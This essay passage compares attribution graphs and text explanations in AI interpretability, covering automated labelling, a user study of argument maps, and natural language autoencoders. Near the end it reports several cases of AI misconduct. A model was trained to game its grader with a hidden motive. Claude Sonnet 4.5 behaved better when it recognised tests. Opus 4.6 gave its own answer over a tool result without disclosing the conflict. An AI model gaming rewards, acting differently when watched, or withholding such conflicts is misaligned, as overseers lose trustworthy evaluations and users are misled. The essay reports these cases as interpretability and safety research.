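The method usually found the middle step of two-step questions. Patel and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about states and half about countries. In 97 of the graphs, the annotator found a group for the right state or country. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely.

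The names were much less useful for arithmetic. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 group names described a step in the calculation. Most named digits or symbols from the problem, such as "plus signs". These names wouldn't help a reader find separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer, like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma may add numbers differently, but the names don't describe any other method either. Even so, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it shows how the model works.

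### A tidy line of reasoning

Labels can make a computation look more orderly than it is, partly because annotators aim for order. Patel and colleagues instruct GPT-5 mini to produce "a cohesive attribution graph that highlights the main intent and meaning of the prompt". The annotator sees the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, but not the arrows between the features. It leaves out groups with no clear connection to the question or the answer. If several groups reflect another meaning of a word, it merges them under a name such as "capital (general)", so a reader might not learn that some of the features respond to finance.

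In the graphs for the 100 two-step prompts, the annotator left about 40% of the features ungrouped. Pruning had already removed most of the nodes, so the remaining features had relatively strong influence on the output. Some of the ungrouped features may be uninteresting, such as those for punctuation. But readers who see only the named groups can't tell how much of the computation the annotator left out.

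As safeguards, the instructions also require the annotator to take names from the feature descriptions rather than from the prompt, and tell it to keep groups that represent competing answers. People who annotate by hand are also tempted to look for a coherent story, and they usually have no written rules that others can inspect.

Familiar words can also make readers less critical of the arrows, because names alone can suggest causes and people are more easily convinced by causes that fit together. Most readers already know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital, so they could probably guess the labelled graph from the prompt. They might not notice if someone reversed an arrow or removed the shortcut.

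An experiment could test whether readers rely on a graph's arrows or on the words in its boxes. It would ask people to predict the effects of interventions from the same graph with its real labels, with numbers instead, or with the labels shuffled between boxes. Replacing the labels with numbers should make little difference to readers who rely on the arrows, but those who rely on the words should do worse, and worse still with shuffled labels. None of the labelling studies tested readers this way.

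Labels are more useful when they reveal something readers could not have guessed. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, used a language model to select ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The sentence doesn't mention water, but the labels show that many of the active features relate to rivers. This suggested that the model was preparing to name a river, which readers could not have inferred from an unlabeled graph. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

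### When machines write the labels

Arora and colleagues argue that people will need language models to describe a network's parts in words, even if researchers find all the right parts. Labeling a graph with hundreds of features by hand takes hours, so most graphs would have no labels without automation.

Readers of such a graph depend on a second model to understand the first. A wrong label can do harm if they use the graph to make a model safer. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt from a hurried user who has lost track of their pills, to which Llama gave harmful advice 28% of the time. Switching off a group of 13 neurons called "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as a reader would expect from its name. Switching off another group, "urgent medication reminders", lowered it to zero, but Arora and colleagues think this group mainly helps the model follow instructions in general.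 Someone who trusted its name might damage the model's other abilities by switching it off to prevent bad medical advice.

A person can understand a label without having written it. If a reader sees the label "Texas", looks at a few of the texts behind it and correctly predicts the result of a swap, they have good reason to trust the label, whether a person or a machine chose it. With only the finished figure, they have to take either kind of label on trust. But a researcher who labels a graph by hand has to read the texts, and so learns about the features that don't fit. If a machine does all the labelling, there may be nobody who has read the texts and knows about those features.

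The fifth premise is therefore well supported for "Texas", where the texts, the predictions and the swaps agree. It is less well supported for "say Austin", whose descriptions predicted its behaviour poorly. There is very little support for it in the arithmetic graphs, where readers could understand every label and still not know how the model adds.

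## Graphs compared with text as explanations of AI

The Dallas graph loses much of its meaning when numbers replace its labels, so words already provide much of the explanation, and text alone might provide all of it. A writer could leave out the drawing and say in one sentence that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The effort of reading a graph is worthwhile only if people do better with it than with text that gives the same information.

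### The same argument in two forms

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs with text in a study of 204 people recruited online. A language model, GPT-5.4, wrote an argument for a particular answer to a puzzle. Some participants saw the argument as text with headings and bullet points, and others saw it as an argument map, a graph with lines running from reasons to the conclusions they support or oppose. Each node showed only a few keywords, but participants could hover over it to read the full statement and could collapse branches they didn't need.

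Of the participants, 107 worked on verbal puzzles, such as putting seven objects in order from a list of clues. The other 97 worked on visual puzzles, in which they chose the picture that completed a pattern. Each person did 15 puzzles. For each one, they gave an answer, read the argument and then gave a final answer. On five of the puzzles, the researchers had made GPT-5.4 argue for a wrong answer.

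The table shows, in percentage points, how people with graphs differed from people with text. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures without asterisks follow from the gap Wang and colleagues report between the two kinds of puzzle.

| What participants did | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong argument (over-trust) | −14.4* | about +11 |
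| Rejected a correct argument (under-trust) | about +3 | +18.6* |
| Gave the right answer despite a wrong argument (error correction) | +12.7* | −23.3* |
| Accepted a correct argument or rejected a wrong one | about +3 | −16.5* |

On verbal puzzles, graphs made people less likely to follow a wrong argument and only slightly more likely to reject a correct one. The graphs therefore probably helped people tell good arguments from bad ones, rather than just making them more suspicious of every argument.

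The improvement was clearest on hard verbal puzzles, where over-trust fell by 20 percentage points. Each person saw four hard puzzles with a wrong argument, so on average they followed 0.8 fewer wrong arguments. Graphs had no reliable effect on easy verbal puzzles, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong argument, so the study provides little evidence about whether graphs help on easy puzzles.

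With graphs, people who said they enjoy thinking hard reduced their over-trust more than others did. But they also became more likely to reject correct arguments, so some of their improvement may have come from general suspicion.

People did worse on visual puzzles with graphs than with text. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the graph and the task. To check a claim about a pattern, people have to look at the picture, but an argument map turns the picture into statements elsewhere on the screen. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the map separates information that readers need to use together. But the text had the same drawback, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Participants spent 28 seconds on a visual puzzle with a graph and 37 seconds with text. They may have read less of the argument with the graph because it hid the full statements until they hovered over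 the nodes.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that the graphs led people to trust flawed arguments more on visual puzzles. Their results support this only weakly, because the rise in over-trust could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that people with graphs rejected more correct arguments.

Participants' ratings ranked the two forms in the opposite order. On verbal puzzles, people with graphs were less satisfied than people with text and felt they had learned less. On visual puzzles, they were more satisfied and more engaged, and found the explanations more helpful. A designer who chose the form users preferred would have picked the worse one for both kinds of puzzle. People may have rated the verbal graphs lower partly because the graphs exposed the AI's mistakes. About 23% of the people who used them linked their confidence in the design to the AI's accuracy, compared with 6%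 of those who used graphs for visual puzzles.

These results may not carry over to graphs of what happens inside a model. An arrow in an argument map means that one statement is a reason for another. GPT-5.4 wrote its argument to defend an answer it had already been given, so the graph could not show how a model had arrived at that answer. People could also check each step against the clues in the puzzle. A reader who doubts the arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" in a graph of a model's internals can't check it against the prompt and has to run an intervention or trust someone who did.

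It is also unclear which part of the design helped on verbal puzzles, because the graphs differed from the text in their arrows, keywords and collapsible branches. Participants rated the option to reveal details gradually as the most helpful feature, but their ratings don't show whether it improved their answers.

Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues asked ten people to try an early version and sketch improvements. Several complained about crowded graphs and nodes that contained whole sentences. One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes each, or 9 to 20 nodes in total. Published attribution graphs of about nine boxes would meet this limit, but most pruned graphs would not.

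### An earlier study of book recommendations

Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, also found that people's preferences and their other ratings disagreed. They gave 66 people a book recommendation and explained it in three ways:

- a sentence that named similar books the person had chosen
- a graph that linked books with readers in common and used colour to show which books had similar characteristics
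- a chart of how much each property of the books had contributed

Participants ranked the graph first 29 times, second 24 times and last 13 times. Yet the sentence scored higher than the graph on what the researchers call "objective understanding".

Participants only rated how far they agreed with statements about the system, although that name suggests a test with right and wrong answers. One statement was about whether they believed the system had recommended the book because it was similar to books they had chosen. People given the sentence had just read that this was the reason, whereas people given the graph had to work it out from the colours of the nodes. Nobody had to predict what the system would recommend to someone else.

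The study is therefore better evidence about impressions than about understanding. Still, the 23 participants who considered themselves experts judged the sentence more usable than the graph, which is relevant because attribution graphs are mostly for specialists. In earlier interviews about a different graph, some experts had called such explanations "very easily interpretable" and saw no need to turn them into words.

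### What users of attribution graphs report

Neither experiment used graphs of a model's internal causes. Researchers could adapt the *Graphionale* design to such graphs by showing one circuit as a graph to some readers and as prose to others, with a false step in some versions. Readers would then predict the results of interventions already run on the model.

Researchers who work with attribution graphs have reported how useful they find them, but this is weaker evidence because they are judging their own understanding and sometimes their own invention. In March 2025, for example, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts. The estimate did not include a comparison with text explanations.

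The estimate also combines different kinds of failure. A graph can be unsatisfying because the important computation happened in attention, because error nodes block the path, or because the paths are too tangled to follow. Drawing the graph better could help only with tangled paths. In the first two cases, a written account of the same graph would have the same gaps.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) described the output of attribution graphs and similar tools as "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". Anthropic developed attribution graphs, so it has experience of this difficulty. But it made the remark while announcing a method that produces text, so it had an interest in presenting graphs as harder to read.

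### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the new method. It starts with the model's running total at one token position and one layer, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. The method has two parts, both adapted from the language model under study:

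1. The verbalizer receives the vector, h, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Its attempt is ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a close match, and trains the reconstructor to make the match closer.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

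Here h̄ is the average of all the vectors, and ‖h − ĥ‖ is the distance between the original and the reconstruction. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their texts missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

This score can be high even if the text is false or unreadable. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, so that the verbalizer began with ordinary English. The two parts could still have developed a private code. To check, they paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

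One test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the text to describe a mouse, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activity. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the change worked cleanly only about half the time. The researchers only had to edit a few words to set up this test, whereas a similar test with an attribution graph requires finding the right features first.

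The text can also describe something nobody thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's texts described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model began its answer. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

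The method's main weakness is that the text it produces is often wrong. For the couplet, the text quoted phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about other prompts and found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims, and the writing got worse.

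Readers can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model was planning or suspected. The verbalizer might also infer something itself and report it as something the model had represented. The essay *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace a statement in the text back to the part of the activity that led to it, a problem Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The labels in an attribution graph may be wrong, but every edge comes from a known calculation.

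Text also has a size problem. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so explaining a single layer for a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose which parts to translate. In one safety test, they sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's answers to check whether the model suspected it was being tested. This method detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the samples missed the short passages where it did so. A small sample of texts can therefore omit something important, just as a pruned graph can.

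Anthropic reports a test in which an auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The model put chocolate in recipes, for example, because it had learned that the system grading its answers scored such recipes higher. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3% of the time without it. The test measured performance, but the auditor was itself a language model, and its other tools included a list of features but no attribution graphs. The result therefore shows that the verbalizer's texts can help a machine investigate a model, but not that people understand text better than graphs.

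### Why laboratories changed their priorities

Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why DeepMind's team now concentrates on specific safety problems. They think a near-complete account of a model is still far out of reach, and that the field's successes so far came from partial understanding.

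One example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers learned something important about the model without tracing how it recognised the tests.

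DeepMind's team also regrets how it studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features much as transcoders do. The researchers spent much of 2024 measuring progress by how well a few features could reproduce the original activity, and later decided that this had taught them little. They also tested the practical prediction that classifiers built from such features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false. This is a reason to doubt some of the nodes in an attribution graph, but it doesn't show whether people can follow the arrows between good nodes.

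*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. By this standard, a researcher should build a graph only when simpler methods have failed. This is an argument about effort, and a graph could still be justified for some questions. Giving up on a complete explanation doesn't count against graphs either, since every pruned graph is partial.

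*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that it is unfair to judge methods that produce understanding by whether they beat a simple alternative on a practical task. Researchers who judge every method this way may abandon one that explains a model well but doesn't yet improve a score. So a decline in the use of graphs would not show that people had failed to understand them.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Over the past year, the interpretability team has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include that models are doing more reasoning without writing it down, and that incidents in which models have misbehaved need to be investigated. The team found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and easier to translate the model's internal activity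 into text. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Text is more practical for monitoring because other language models can search or summarise thousands of short descriptions, whereas a person may need a long time to interpret one graph. But someone investigating a single serious incident can spend that time. Lindsey also mentions a need to explain the causes of misbehaviour to the public. Either graphs or text might suit this purpose, and the choice should depend on what the public can learn from each.

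Cammarata remains optimistic about explaining mechanisms. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the common view that most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has later design improvements but the same size and training data. He also thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in much larger models.

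If he is right, researchers could draw more graphs with a model's own neurons as nodes, as Arora and colleagues did with Llama. These graphs would need no replacement model and would have no error nodes. Readers would still have to follow the paths and decide which ones matter.

### What prose hides and what a graph hides

Prose can make a computation seem simpler than it is. The sentence "The model recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then names the capital of Texas" is easy to remember, but it omits the shortcut to the answer and the separate path from the word "capital". Readers can't tell from the sentence that anything is missing or how much each path contributes. A writer who adds these details must describe the paths one after another, even if the model computes them side by side, and readers have to work out how they fit together.

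Drawing a graph forces the author to be more definite, because they have to decide where the arrows go. In prose, the author can write that "Dallas" and "capital" both play a role in the answer without saying whether the two act separately or through a common step. A skilled reader of the graph can notice a missing path or two paths that meet in an unexpected place.

A graph hides other things, such as how a grill's gas and igniter combine to produce the flame, which a writer could explain in one sentence. The writer could also explain which arrows the researchers tested, what a label covers, and why the word "National" may matter more than its weak paths suggest. Adding all of this to the graph would take so many symbols that the graph would become hard to read.

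Each of the verbalizer's texts also describes the model's activity at only one point, so it can mention both Texas and Austin without showing whether one led to the other. Attribution graphs are meant to show how representations combine across layers and what algorithm a model uses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the verbalizer can't show either.

The researchers used both graphs and text to investigate one puzzling answer. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct result was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

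The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

They then built an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, which confirmed that it had worked out the answer early. The graph also showed that part of the texts' account was wrong. The model had drawn on both its own answer and the tool's result, and its own answer had the stronger influence.
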